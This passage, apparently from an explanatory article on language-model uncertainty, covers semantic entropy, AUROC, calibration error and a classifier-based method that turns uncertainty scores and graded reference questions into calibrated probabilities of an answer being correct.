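The score separates right from wrong answers equally well in both rows, so its AUROC can be the same. But the answers given are much less reliable in the second row because the model got more answers wrong to begin with.

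The distribution of scores is likely to change in practice. A new model may give more consistent answers across samples, and questions with several right answers raise the entropy of correct responses. A different temperature, number of samples or entailment model can also shift the scores. Any of these changes is a reason to retest the threshold on newly graded answers.

### Turning scores into probabilities

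A probability of being right is easier to act on than an entropy. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining to answer does neither. The system should then answer only if its probability of being right is above 90%. An entropy of 0.5 does not by itself show whether that condition is met.

The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error measures departures from this. It is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar predictions, weighted by group size. A system that assigned every answer the model's overall accuracy would have an error near zero but could not tell a good answer from a bad one, so calibration has to be checked alongside a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

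In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) argue that anyone who deploys a model should already have graded answers from testing it. They use these answers to train a classifier that predicts whether a new answer is right. The classifier's inputs can include semantic entropy, the graph-based scores or any other uncertainty score.

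The classifier also uses the model's results on similar questions. The program sets aside some graded questions as a reference set and converts each question into an embedding. For a new question, it finds the $k$ most similar questions in the reference set. It gives the classifier the similarity of each one and whether the model answered it correctly, along with the averages and standard deviations of both. This adds $2k + 4$ inputs, so with three uncertainty scores and ten similar questions, the classifier has 27 inputs.

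Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently outperformed existing methods across several models and datasets and gave calibrated probabilities. The best type of classifier depended on the task. The extra computation is small compared with generating an answer. The method needs only one answer if the chosen scores can be computed from a single answer.

The graded questions also supply information that sampling cannot. If a model gives the same wrong answer about sotorasib in all ten samples, a record of mistakes on similar questions about cancer drugs could still lower the predicted probability that the answer is correct. This requires a reference set that includes such questions, correctly graded.

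A calibrated probability can also mislead users if the questions they ask differ from the graded questions used for calibration. Kuhn and colleagues warn that systematic mistakes in measuring or communicating uncertainty could create misplaced confidence, and advise extensive testing in the setting where people will use the system. Their experiments, like those of Lin and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues, compared scores with graded benchmark answers. A test with users would also have to measure whether people notice a warning, and whether they check the answer or ignore it.
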